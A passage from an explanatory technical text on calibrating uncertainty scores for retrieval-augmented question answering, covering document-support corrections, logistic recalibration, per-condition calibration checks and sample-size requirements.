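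Soudani and colleagues propose a correction that also assumes documents are correct. They multiply the uncertainty score by a factor that depends mainly on how well the document supports the new answer. In one version, if the new answer differs from the model's original one, the factor is 0.30 when the document fully supports only the new answer and 1.20 when it supports neither. For Llama 2 on TriviaQA, this raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.734 to 0.798. But if the document is false, the correction makes a wrong answer that follows the document look more certain.

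*Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025) uses the predicted usefulness of each passage to estimate whether the answer will be right. This method can fail even when the passages are accurate. In one example, the passages scored highly, but Gemma 2 9B named the wrong magazine.

### Using an internal score in practice

An internal score can be useful without measuring the model's certainty, provided that its probabilities match how often the answers are right. To check this, one needs a sample of labelled answers produced with the prompt and the kind of reference text that the system will actually use. If the probabilities are off, a simple correction is to fit two numbers, a and b, to the labelled sample:

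corrected p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(az + b)))

If new text has added 1 to every logit and accuracy hasn't changed, the fit should give values near a = 1 and b = −1, and the correction moves an answer at 73% back to 50%. If the text has doubled every logit, a should be about 0.5 and b about 0. As long as a is positive, the correction doesn't change the ranking of answers, so it can't restore AUROC when the new text has lowered it, as reasoning prompts often do for detectors based on token probabilities. Restoring it would require a different score or a probe trained on the new prompt.

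The labelled sample should include questions with no document, a relevant document, an irrelevant one and a misleading one, since the score could fail in any of these situations. Calibration should be checked separately for each. For example, a probe might give every answer a 70% chance of being correct, when answers are right 90% of the time with relevant documents and 50% of the time with misleading ones. If these two kinds of document are equally common, the probe will look perfectly calibrated overall but be off by 20 percentage points for each kind. If misleading documents later become more common, it will be overconfident overall as well.

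The sample also has to be large enough. Among 100 answers with a true accuracy of 70%, the observed accuracy has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. A sample of 100 is therefore enough to detect a shift from 50% to 73%, but not one from 70% to 75%.

Any change to the instruction, search system, document collection or model version requires a new labelled sample. Claiming that such a change has made the model itself more certain also requires a separate measure of certainty, such as semantic entropy.
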